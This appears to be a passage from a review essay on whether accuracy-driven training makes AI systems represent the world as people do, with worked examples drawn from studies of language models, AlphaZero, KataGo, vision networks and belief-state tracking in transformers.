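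Surprisal is also calculated from the output of a model's last layer, so it is only indirect evidence about internal representations. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues took the final step that turns a vector into word probabilities and applied it to the vectors of earlier layers in 21 models. The internal layers of large models predicted reading data at least as well as the smaller models did.

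The best layer depended on the task. For people who read a set of stories by pressing a key, the average improvement in fit was 23.8 for layers between 20% and 40% of the way through the model and 7.1 for the last fifth. For people who had to choose the correct next word of the same stories from two options, which takes longer, the figures were 4.3 and 31.8. Early layers seem to correspond to fast reactions and later ones to slower, more thorough processing. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) adds that, among equally surprising words, people take longer to read those for which a model's prediction settles in a later layer.

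This is the best evidence that large language models keep human-like internal representations even as their outputs diverge from what readers expect. However, searching for the best layer favours deeper models, and the models in this study had between 6 and 64 layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected the same bias in other comparisons.

### Predicting text is partly imitating people

All of these models learned from text that people wrote, which makes it hard to say why they resemble people. Suppose P is the distribution of words with which people continue a text, and Q is the distribution a model predicts. The model's average log loss is

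loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q),

where H(P) measures how varied the human continuations are and KL is the divergence introduced earlier. Nothing the model does can change H(P), so the only way to lower the loss is to bring Q closer to P.

For a language model, being accurate is largely the same as writing the way people do. If people continue a sentence with "cat" 60% of the time and "truck" 40% of the time, a model that predicts 60% and 40% has a loss of 0.97 bits, the lowest possible. A model that predicts 90% and 10% has a loss of 1.42 bits, even though "cat" is the top answer in both cases. If a model also resembles people in other ways, the resemblance could come from the pressure to be accurate or from the content of its training text.

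The formula also suggests why accurate models can differ from readers. P combines the writing of millions of people, including experts on many subjects, and each writer already knew what they meant to say. No single reader has all that knowledge, so as a model gets better at predicting human writing as a whole, its predictions can become less like any one reader's.

Several of the results above suggest that human text is the main cause of the likeness. FastText matched human similarity judgements well although it isn't accurate in any general sense, and GPT-5.4 is far more capable but isn't the most human-like. In the table of training stages, the clearest gains came from example responses and preferences, which come from people or from models trained on human text. Neural predictivity also came close to its maximum long before the models stopped improving. But the models had also gained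 much of their accuracy by then, so these results can't rule out that accuracy helps up to a point.

Image classifiers have the same problem in a milder form, because people took their training photographs and chose the labels. To separate the effect of accuracy from that of human-made data, researchers need systems that became highly accurate without any human examples.

### Game programs that never saw a human game

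AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is one such system. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and random moves, and became stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether it had nevertheless acquired human chess concepts, such as material balance, king safety and piece mobility. They chose concepts that Stockfish, another chess program, calculates with formulas its programmers wrote. They used linear regression to predict the value of each concept from AlphaZero's internal numbers, for each layer and at many points in training.

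Many of the concepts could be predicted well from the trained network but much less well from the untrained one. Most of the change came in roughly the first hundred thousand of a million training steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between versions of the program and judged that it first learned the value of material, then king safety, and later which attacks were likely to succeed.

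AlphaZero began with a wide range of opening moves and narrowed it, while human players began with a few favourites and tried more alternatives over the centuries.

These results show that a system that never learned from human games can still acquire concepts people use. But the method could only find concepts the researchers had listed in advance, and although it shows that the information is present, it doesn't show whether the program uses it as a person would.

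In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for chess concepts that humans had not already listed. They looked for directions in the network's internal space that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if another network could learn from examples of it and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried again with new positions. All four did better the second time.

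The new concepts often combined familiar ideas in unusual ways, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage. So the program had concepts that the best human players lacked, but these concepts were close enough to human ones for those players to learn something from them. The study had only four players and no comparison group that studied other positions, so it can't show how much the players learned or whether they understood the concepts as the network represents them.

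Go allows a more direct comparison of human data and self-play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one on the moves of strong human players and one by self-play. The first was better at predicting human moves, but the second soon became the stronger player. Because the networks shared a design, the difference in how human-like their choices were came from their training. This result concerns moves, not internal representations, but it is what one would expect if human-made data accounts for much of the human-likeness of language models.

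Other Go programs have weaknesses that people don't share. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program to look for mistakes by KataGo, a leading Go program that learned mainly by self-play. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any person. In the most successful attack, it let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the ring. Amateurs can see this danger, and a strong amateur learned the method and beat top programs without a computer's help.

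KataGo's internal representation of whether a group is safe therefore seems to work in ordinary positions but fail when the group forms a loop. A person who understands that a surrounded group is in danger can apply the idea to a group of any shape, so KataGo's representation lacks structural likeness to the human one in this respect. Self-play did little to correct this because looped groups rarely arise between two copies of the same program. When researchers trained KataGo to resist the attack, newly trained opponents found other ways to win.

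The games show that a system can acquire some human concepts without human examples. They can't show that accuracy would produce those concepts in every task, because people invented chess and Go and kept the versions they enjoyed playing. Both games have features that suit human thinking, such as few piece types and rules that apply everywhere on the board. Some concepts also follow almost directly from the rules. For example, any strong chess player has to track the king's safety, because losing the king loses the game.

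AlphaZero also differs from a language model in its task, its design and its use of search, so a difference between the two can't be attributed to human data alone. Chess also doesn't involve everyday objects such as dogs, cats and trucks, so studying AlphaZero doesn't show whether a system that learned about the everyday world without any human data would sort such objects as people do.

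## Do human representations depend on limits that machines lack?

AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, but it practiced far more than a person could in a lifetime. Some researchers think that limits such as a short life and a small brain shape human thought. If they are right, selecting a system for accuracy will produce human-like representations only if the system also works under similar limits.

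### Limited time, computation and communication

One way psychologists explain a particular ability is to identify the problem it solves and work out the ideal solution. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) starts from this method and asks what all the problems that people face have in common. He answers that people have limited time, limited computation, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another.

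People live for less than a million hours, which limits how much data they can learn from. To survive, they must also learn some things, such as how to recognise a tiger, from far fewer than thousands of examples. They therefore need a strong inductive bias, meaning the factors besides the data that affect what a learner concludes.

Suppose a tiger has attacked, and a learner wonders whether all tigers are dangerous or this one was unusual. Both explanations fit the attack equally well, so the conclusion depends on what the learner already believed. A learner who was 90% confident that all tigers are dangerous is still 90% confident, and avoids the next one. If a new tiger is certain to attack when all tigers are dangerous and has a 10% chance of attacking otherwise, each further attack multiplies the odds that all tigers are dangerous by ten. Three more attacks would then raise the confidence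 of a learner who started at 1% to 91%.

Developers can often give machines the extra examples. Griffiths calculates that the text used to train GPT-3 would take over 5,000 years to speak aloud without stopping. At the same rate, the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 would take about 190,000 years. Developers often find it easier to add data than to devise a good inductive bias, so they have little reason to reproduce the human one. They face something closer to the human limit when data are scarce, as in cosmology, or when a program has to adapt quickly to a new user.

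These figures make the contrast look somewhat larger than it is, because people do not start from nothing. Griffiths compares evolution to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large dataset. A pretrained language model can also learn a new task from a few examples. However, its pretraining may not have given it the same biases that evolution gave people.

Griffiths argues that people break problems into parts and reuse old solutions because their computation is limited. Suppose each step of a task offers ten options and the goal is six steps away. There are 10⁶, or a million, routes to check. Someone who knows a useful halfway point can plan two stretches of three steps, which takes 2 × 10³ = 2,000 checks, though the best route may not pass through that point.

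Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves from every position, but the solutions have little structure, and he describes them as a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human methods take about 50 moves, but they use subgoals, such as completing one side, and a short booklet can explain them. He uses the same argument to explain why some moves by Go programs look alien to experts. The programs pick these moves for a small expected advantage much later in the game, and the moves need not serve any subgoal a person would recognise.

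*Less is More* (2025) makes a related argument about energy, which limits how much people can hold in mind at once and how fast their neurons can fire. It cites the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's proposal that brains respond to such limits by using efficient codes, which transmit as much information as possible through unreliable neurons.

Machines share this second limit more than the first. They have much more computing power than they used to, but no Go program can search every line of play to the end of the game, and developers have to pay for the computing they use. Humans and machines differ in how tight this limit is, but both have it, so we would expect AI systems to have some reusable parts.

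Because people's communication is limited, they need teaching, writing and institutions that outlast their members. Griffiths also cites the suggestion that language builds sentences from reusable parts because people have little time to pass on what they know. AI systems can avoid this limit, since a developer can copy everything one system has learned into another. But language models still learn from text, which is a product of the human limit.

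Griffiths concludes that systems without these limits might lack the traits that people associate with human intelligence. His argument explains well why a trait is useful to people, but it is weaker as a prediction about machines, because a trait that helps under one limit may also help for other reasons. For example, breaking a problem into subgoals could make a solution easier to learn even for a system with ample computing power.

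### A fixed set of parts

*Conscious as a solution to a biological problem*, an abstract on the website of the AI & Humanity Lab at the University of Hong Kong, gives an engineering version of the argument. It is about consciousness, but its claims about efficiency also apply to how a system organises its representations.

According to the abstract, a brain has to grow from a single cell, using wiring patterns that evolved early and are hard to change. Its parts evolved for sensing and movement, and people now use modified versions of them for everything else. An animal also can't add more brain when a problem is hard, so a highly specialised, rarely used part is difficult to justify. When a young mammal sees a predator for the first time, it does best to use every available part of its brain at once to decide what to do.

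Software seldom faces such an emergency, because it can pass a problem to a larger model, run a separate program or spend longer on the answer. According to the abstract, an organisation that suits brains will therefore often be inefficient for AI.

Its main example is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work largely separately, and a shared workspace makes a small selection of information available to all of them. A workspace simplifies wiring, according to the abstract. Connecting 20 processors directly, with a link in each direction between every pair, takes 20 × 19 = 380 links, while connecting each one to and from a central hub takes 40. Broadcasting also uses processors that would otherwise be idle, but this matters less if a company can assemble the services it needs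 for each task.

This argument applies better to a collection of programs than to a single neural network. Once training ends, a language model has to use the same fixed weights for every question, so in this respect it is much like a brain. Even separate services need some common format for exchanging results. The abstract presents its claim as a matter of probability and does not defend a particular account of what consciousness does for the brain.

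### What a wiring cost or noise would change

Researchers can add a biological limit to a network's training. For a wiring cost, they give every unit a position and minimise

task loss + λ Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between units i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and λ sets how much wiring matters. Suppose four units respond to dogs, cats, cars and trucks, and sit in a row one step apart. The dog and cat units share a connection of weight 1, and so do the car and truck units. In the order dog, cat, car, truck, the wiring cost is 1 + 1 = 2. In the order dog, car, cat, truck, it is 2 + 2 = 4. Accuracy is the same either way, but the wiring cost favours putting related units together. Neuroscientists call this kind of orderly layout topography, and it is common in the brain.

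Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate vision networks predict monkey neurons less well. They find it hard to imagine how topography, the spatial layout of neurons, or neuronal noise could emerge in a network unless researchers induced it. This is a judgement, not an experimental result, but it is plausible for topography because the units of an ordinary network have no positions. They are more open-minded about recurrence and feedback, in which later stages of processing affect earlier ones, and suggest that a less constrained network might learn the same strategies with the right data and training objective.

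A brain-like layout also doesn't guarantee human-like geometry. Rearranging these four units, like swapping the two hidden units earlier, leaves every distance between representations unchanged. A penalty on wiring would affect the geometry only if it also changed what the units respond to, for example by removing some long connections.

Noise can affect geometry directly, but it doesn't always make it more human-like. In the earlier pair of animal-scoring networks, the stretched one matched the original's scores but had a less human-like geometry. The original network multiplies its two hidden units by −3 and 6, so if random noise with a standard deviation of 1 disturbs each unit, the noise in its score has a standard deviation of √(9 + 36), or 6.7. The stretched network multiplies them by −1 and 6, which gives √(1 + 36), or 6.1. With this noise, the original would label the cat correctly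 67% of the time and the stretched network 69%, so selection for accuracy would favour the less human-like geometry. An energy penalty on activity would instead favour the original, because the stretched network's first unit is three times as active. The effect of biological limits can therefore depend on how they combine.

### A workspace that nobody designed

The best evidence against the biological argument comes from language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models developed something like a global workspace during training, although nobody designed them to have one.

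The researchers looked for internal representations that a model is ready to put into words. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a vector that every layer reads and adds to. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change to this vector, hₗ, affects the final layer's vectors at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ.

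Multiplying Jₗ by the matrix that turns the final vector into word scores gives one direction for each token. Adding activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. The researchers call combinations of a few such directions the J-space. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, so a comparison of overall geometry would mostly reflect activity outside the J-space.

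To test whether models use these directions to reason, the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the J-space although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When they replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

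A workspace should also make the same information available for different purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when made at double strength. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly active in the J-space.

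Much of the model's processing does not depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice exam questions or sentiment judgements.

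This resembles the division in people between deliberate reasoning and automatic processing. The model can also reuse one representation of France in many ways, which is partial evidence that its representations are structured like human ones, but this does not show that the model groups countries as people do.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026) suggest in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that a workspace may be a universal computational solution for flexible processing. Both neuroscientists helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, so they know what to look for but also have a stake in the result. Their commentary draws on several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team, which ran further experiments in response.

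They also describe clear differences from the brain. Human working memory holds about three or four items, while the J-space has about 25 active directions. Many of these are aspects of one idea, however, and only about six words were present at once when the model processed lists of unrelated words. The brain's workspace depends on loops that sustain activity, whereas a language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers and can use information from earlier tokens. The theory also predicts specialised neurons with long connections, but the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents. Dehaene and Naccache think the brain's physical constraints probably favoured such dedicated cells. Biology may therefore explain how brains build a workspace, but not why they have one.

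### Did the models have limits of their own?

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that learning systems converge on this organisation under the right computational pressures, and that it is "not an accident of biological implementation". Those pressures may include limits like those Griffiths describes.

A model's vectors have a limited number of dimensions, but this limit alone seems unlikely to explain why so few directions are active. If concepts lie along random directions in d dimensions, reading one of them while k others are equally active brings interference of about √(k/d), compared with a signal of 1. With 10,000 dimensions, 25 other concepts would cause interference of only 0.05, and it would take 2,500 to reach 0.5. This estimate is simplified, since real directions aren't random and the rest of the model's activity also takes up space.

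Depth is a more convincing candidate. A model has a fixed number of layers in which to produce each token, so it has to finish one step early enough for later layers to use the result. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the J-space at successively later layers. Writing out the steps eases this constraint because the model can read its own intermediate results. Consistent with this, removing J-space directions harmed performance on mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning.

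Limits on a model's weights and training also favour shared representations. Suppose there are 40 ways to hint at France in a text, such as mentioning the Louvre, and 50 questions to ask about the country. Linking every hint directly to every answer takes 2,000 connections, but linking them through one representation of France takes 90. The training text will also lack many of the 2,000 combinations, and a shared representation lets the model handle those too. This is close to Griffiths's account of why people reuse partial solutions. The finding therefore counts against the idea that a workspace requires a brain's wiring or an animal's need to act at once, but is compatible with the idea that limited computation and data produce reusable parts.

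If limits are the cause, larger models might rely on a workspace less. Swaps succeeded more often in Sonnet and Opus than in Haiku, which does not suggest less reliance, but this is a poor test because the method may identify the relevant directions better in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the workspace changes with model size or when it first appears in training.

Human text is harder to rule out as a source of the workspace. The workspace was present before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so that training can't be its only source. But the text predictor had already learned from human writing, which is full of explanations and answers to questions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space consists of words because words are all the model can produce, and predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual component. A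 stronger test of the role of human data would be to look for a workspace in a system that never learned from people, such as a game program trained by self-play.

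## Does making a system more human-like make it more accurate?

Developers who select systems for accuracy alone will tend to get human-like representations if those representations make systems more accurate. If the representations have no effect on accuracy or reduce it, developers will have to aim for them deliberately.

Suppose a developer trains 100 networks and keeps the most accurate one. If accuracy and likeness to people both follow a bell curve, the chosen network's accuracy will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Its expected likeness to people, in standard deviations above average, is 2.5 times the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected likeness would be 1.25 standard deviations above average. With 0.099, the figure reported earlier for ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out choices, it would be only 0.25.

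A correlation can't show whether being more human-like makes a network more accurate, though. Existing networks also differ in training data and objective, which affect how human-like they are, and the most accurate ones have stopped getting better at predicting brain recordings. A more direct test is to make a network more human-like and measure whether its accuracy changes.

### Penalising a network for using the wrong regions

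Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, introduced a training method called the neural harmonizer. It uses the ClickMe maps described earlier, which show the parts of each picture that people marked as important. For each picture with a human map, the training program computes the network's own map of how much each pixel affects its output. It makes smaller, blurred copies of both maps, so that the comparison covers broad regions as well as details. It then rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and replaces negative values with 0, which leaves only the most important regions. The full training objective is

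classification loss + λ₁ Σ (distance between the two maps at each scale) + λ₂ Σ (weight)²,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the extra terms count.

For example, people might give a dog's face a value of 3, its body 1, and the grass and a watermark 0. A network might give the watermark 3, the body 1, and the face and the grass 0. After rescaling, only the face is above zero in the human map, and only the watermark is above zero in the network's map. Both values are 1.63, so the distance between the maps is √(1.63² + 1.63²), or 2.31. The distance would fall to zero if the network gave the face 3 and the watermark 0.

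Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. A vision transformer's match with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, where 100% means matching people as well as they match one another. Its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. ResNet50 and VGG16 improved similarly, while EfficientNetB0 became much more human-like but hardly more accurate.

The transformer also became more human-like in a way the training had not targeted. In a separate experiment, 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. As more of the important features became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, while the ordinary transformer needed more of the picture. Fel and colleagues left other possible benefits, such as better visual reasoning, to future work.

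So the same design could be both more accurate and more human-like, but training on labels alone had not produced that result. A developer comparing the two finished transformers by accuracy would keep the harmonized one, but it existed only because researchers had collected human maps and built them into the training. The maps also give a network extra information about where to look, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from that information rather than from being more human-like. Developers can also raise accuracy in other ways. The most accurate network in the study, a ConvNeXt at 85.8%, was not harmonized, and its maps had only a 22% match with people's.

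### Fitting the geometry to odd-one-out choices

A second method builds on the linear reweighting described earlier, which changes a network's geometry after training. Researchers leave the network itself unchanged and replace each vector x with Wx + b. They fit the matrix W and the constant vector b to people's odd-one-out choices.

Without a further constraint, W could discard information that the human choices don't test. Suppose the first number in a vector represents whether something is an animal and the second represents how dark it is, and we measure the similarity of two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products.

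| | Original | Colour removed | Colour reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| White dog | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (1.2, −0.8) |
| Black truck | (−1, 2) | (−2, 0) | (−1.2, 1.6) |
| Odd one out | white dog | truck | truck |
| Penalty | 0 | 2 | 0.08 |

Both changes produce the human answer, but removing colour makes the two dogs identical. The penalty in the last row discourages this. It is the sum of the squared differences between W and a matrix that stretches every direction equally. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used this penalty when fitting such a transform to SigLIP, a model trained on pictures and text. The transformed model agreed with 61.7% of human choices, compared with a ceiling of 66.67%.

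This kind of transform doesn't necessarily change ordinary accuracy. If W is invertible, a new final layer can undo it, as in the earlier example of recoded hidden vectors, so a classifier with plenty of labelled pictures could do equally well before and after. The geometry matters more when there are few labels. Suppose a learner has one labelled animal, the white dog, and one labelled vehicle, the black truck. In the original geometry, the black dog is more similar to the truck (1) than to the white dog (0), so the learner would call it a vehicle. With colour reduced, its similarity is −0.16 to the truck and 0.80 to the white dog, so the learner correctly calls it an animal.

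### A teacher that imitates human choices

A linear transform can only stretch and combine features that a network already has. Changing the network more deeply takes more data than people have provided. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that the millions of human odd-one-out choices cover only a few thousand images. Powerful vision models trained directly on these choices soon overfit to those images and forget much of what they had learned.

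The study by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, which *Nature* published in 2025, gets around this in three steps:

1. The transformed SigLIP model becomes a "teacher" that predicts how people would judge new pictures. Its training targets are probabilities, so it learns which choices divide people as well as which answer is most common.
2. The researchers sort the ImageNet pictures into clusters according to the teacher's vectors. They draw two pictures from one cluster and a third from another, and record the probability the teacher gives to each possible pair. They call the resulting dataset AligNet.
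3. They train other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities. A penalty on changes to a student's weights helps it keep what it already knew.

The third step directly rewards a network for placing dogs nearer to cats than to trucks, which ordinary classification does not do. To measure the effect, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet.

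| Pictures in the triplet | Students before | Students after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| On either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The students can exceed the agreement between people because the researchers compared them with the majority answer, which any one person often rejects.

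Before this training, some students had learned from labels and others from captions or from pictures alone. Image classifiers did very well at category boundaries, which they had learned from labels. But on pictures from broadly different categories, one scored 36%, when guessing would give 33%. In that network, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the training, the lizards lay closer to other animals.

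Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested whether the students had become more useful. In one-shot learning, where a classifier gets one labelled picture per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On one set of pet photographs, DINOv2, a model that had learned without labels, became 2.7 times as accurate. The students also improved on all four tests in which the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of the same category. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify more often than people do, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

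These benefits for robustness and for learning from few examples don't show that the students would do better on an ordinary test with plenty of training data, so a developer who looked only at ordinary test scores might see little reason to prefer the students.

The gains may also have causes other than human-likeness. The students learned from a strong vision model that had learned from pictures and text, so they may have picked up useful features from it as well as human-like geometry. Comparing students before and after training can't separate these two effects. People also decided which pictures count as the same kind of pet or bird, so organising pictures as people do is likely to help with such tests. It might not help with a task whose answers don't depend on human categories, such as predicting the structure of a protein.

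The students still miss part of human judgement because they represent each picture with one fixed vector. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The canoe and the cart are both vehicles, but when people see the three beside a picture of a deer, they pick the canoe as the odd one out. Letting the context picture change how much each feature counts improved predictions of human choices by up to 15%, and networks already trained on AligNet improved too. The study measured only likeness to human judgement, so it doesn't show whether sensitivity to context would also make a network more accurate.

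### Evidence that likeness is not necessary

Sucholutsky and Griffiths found in *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2023) that networks with either very high or very low similarity to humans learned well from few examples, while those in between did worse.

A simple calculation suggests how disagreeing with people could help. Suppose a network and a person answer many two-way questions about which things are alike, with both answers equally common. If they agree 90% of the time, each of the network's answers carries 0.53 bits of information about the person's. If they agree 10% of the time, the amount is the same, because reversing the network's answers would produce 90% agreement. At 50% agreement, the answers carry no information. If something like this holds for real networks, a developer who chose a network by how well it learned from a few examples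 could pick one from either end of the U.

Another way to test these methods is to see whether the networks learn as people do. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, used two tasks. In one, 91 people sorted pictures as gifts for two cartoon dinosaurs and had to work out from feedback what each dinosaur liked, such as metallic objects. In the other, 82 people chose between two pictures to earn as many points as possible. No picture appeared twice, so people had to generalise from earlier pictures.

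The researchers gave each network's vectors to a simple linear learner, which saw the same pictures and correct answers as a person had. They updated the learner before each new picture and measured how well its predictions matched the person's next choice. Across the networks, accuracy on the tasks correlated with the match to human choices (r = 0.73). Choosing networks by accuracy on these tasks would therefore also have favoured those that predicted people better.

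Making networks more human-like had a less consistent effect. Demircan and colleagues compared networks with and without three kinds of training on human data: the harmonizer; gLocal, a version of the odd-one-out transform; and DreamSim, which fine-tunes networks on similarity judgements about synthetic images. None of them consistently improved the match with people's choices, and DreamSim made it worse. But the harmonizer and gLocal raised task accuracy on average, so human data can make a network more accurate without making it learn more like a person.

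The test of gLocal was also not fully independent of its training. The researchers derived the hidden rules, such as "metallic" or "food-related", from odd-one-out choices in the same collection that gLocal had learned from, so the transform might have strengthened the features that helped with the tasks.

Networks that are more human-like in the evidence they use can be less human-like in their geometry. The better a network matched the ClickMe maps, the worse it tended to predict people's choices in these tasks (a correlation of −0.48). Demircan and colleagues suggest that using the same pixels as people may conflict with grouping whole pictures by meaning as people do. If so, whether human-likeness helps accuracy depends partly on which kind of likeness a developer tries to increase.

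### Mixing classification with a model of images

The methods so far add human judgements to training. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, changed the training objective without adding any. Their networks learn to label pictures and also to estimate how probable each picture is. For a picture x and a label y, the two parts add up:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x).

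The first part on the right is ordinary classification. The second, called generative, measures how well the network models the pictures themselves.

One network can use the same output scores both to classify pictures and to model how probable each picture is. If it gives a picture the scores 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", raising all three by 3 leaves the probability of each label unchanged, so the classifier's accuracy and log loss stay the same. But the probability the network assigns to the picture itself is proportional to the sum of e raised to each score, so the change makes the picture about 20 times (e³) more probable relative to other pictures. The generative part therefore constrains the overall level of the scores, which classification does not.

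Chang Ortega and colleagues varied the weight of the generative part, α, from 0 (classification only) to 1 (modelling images only) in steps of 0.1. The 11 networks in each series shared an architecture and training data. The researchers report that an intermediate mixture was the most human-like on all six comparisons with people. The networks were closest to people at an α of about 0.3 for using the same regions, 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks, and 0.8 for matching how people's labels vary on ambiguous pictures. They were closest near 0.5 or 0.6 for detecting small distortions and for making the same errors on altered pictures.

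The remaining comparison used pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. People almost always go by shape. The networks relied more on shape as α increased, and the best mixtures went by shape about 70% of the time. A network can often label a picture from the texture in a small patch, but to model whole images it also has to capture how the parts fit together. This result is weaker evidence for an intermediate optimum, because reliance on shape kept rising with α. The researchers treat the score at α = 1 as unreliable, since a network trained only to model images never learns to assign labels.

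The best network was never at either end, but this is also fairly weak evidence because it could easily happen by chance. If the differences were pure noise, the best of 11 networks would fall between the ends 9 times out of 11, and the probability of this happening in all of six independent comparisons would be (9/11)⁶, or about 30%. Several of the results rise and fall smoothly, which is better evidence. For example, the networks' maps became more focused on the object up to α = 0.3, then less focused.

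The study argues that mixed networks behave more like humans, but it doesn't claim that they are more accurate. The mixed networks still generalised well to altered pictures, but too much weight on modelling images weakened the distinctions between categories. Mixed training also takes a lot of computation, because each update involves 20 steps of generating artificial pictures for the network to compare with real ones. A developer judged only on correct labels would need a gain in accuracy to justify the extra computation.

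The results suggest that networks trained only to classify could be somewhat more human-like with the same architecture and pictures, but that the classification objective doesn't require it. Adding a generative objective would not by itself determine which kind of human-likeness a developer gets, because that also depends on how the two objectives are weighted. A weighting chosen so that the network uses the same image regions as people would put too little weight on modelling images to best match people's uncertainty.

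## Does accurate prediction lead a system to build a world model?

Language models learn to predict the next token of a sequence, and every sequence comes from some process, such as a conversation, a game or a taxi ride across a city. The best possible predictor has to keep track of the state of that process, which is a good theoretical reason to expect prediction to produce a world model (internal information for predicting how an environment changes). But some systems predict very well and then fail when conditions change slightly.

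### Why the best prediction tracks a hidden state

Suppose a dog in the next room is either awake or asleep, and each minute a listener hears either a bark or silence. The dog barks in half of the minutes when it is awake and never barks when it is asleep. At the end of each minute, it has a 10% chance of switching from one state to the other. The listener can't see the dog, so the most useful thing to track is a belief b, defined as the probability that the dog is awake.

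After a minute of silence, the new belief is

b′ = [0.45b + 0.1(1 − b)] / [0.5b + (1 − b)].

The denominator is the probability of silence, and the numerator is the probability that the minute is silent and ends with the dog awake. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if the dog was awake at the start, and 0.1 if it was asleep. A bark shows that the dog was awake, so the new belief is 0.9.

| Sounds so far | Belief that the dog is awake | Chance of a bark next |
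|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| Silence | 37% | 18% |
| Silence, silence | 28% | 14% |
| Bark | 90% | 45% |
| Bark, silence | 75% | 38% |

A bark is nearly three times as likely after "bark, silence" as after "silence, silence". Both sequences end in silence, so a rule that uses only the last item can't give the best prediction.

Tracking the belief doesn't improve accuracy here, though. The chance of a bark never exceeds 45%, so the best guess is always silence, which is right 75% of the time however much the listener remembers. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore have no reason to prefer a listener who tracks the dog. Tracking does lower log loss, which averages 0.81 bits a minute for a listener who ignores the sounds, 0.76 for one who uses only the last sound, and 0.72 for one who updates the belief every minute.

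Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, apply the general form of this rule to neural networks. A belief η lists the probability of each hidden state, and a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of producing token x while moving from one state to another. After token x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

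A predictor sometimes has to distinguish between two beliefs that give the same prediction for the next token. Suppose a sequence repeats the pattern 0, 1, then a random 0 or 1, and the predictor starts at an unknown point. After "01" and after "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that merged the two cases would predict the next digit just as well but the following digit less accurately.

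### Beliefs inside a transformer

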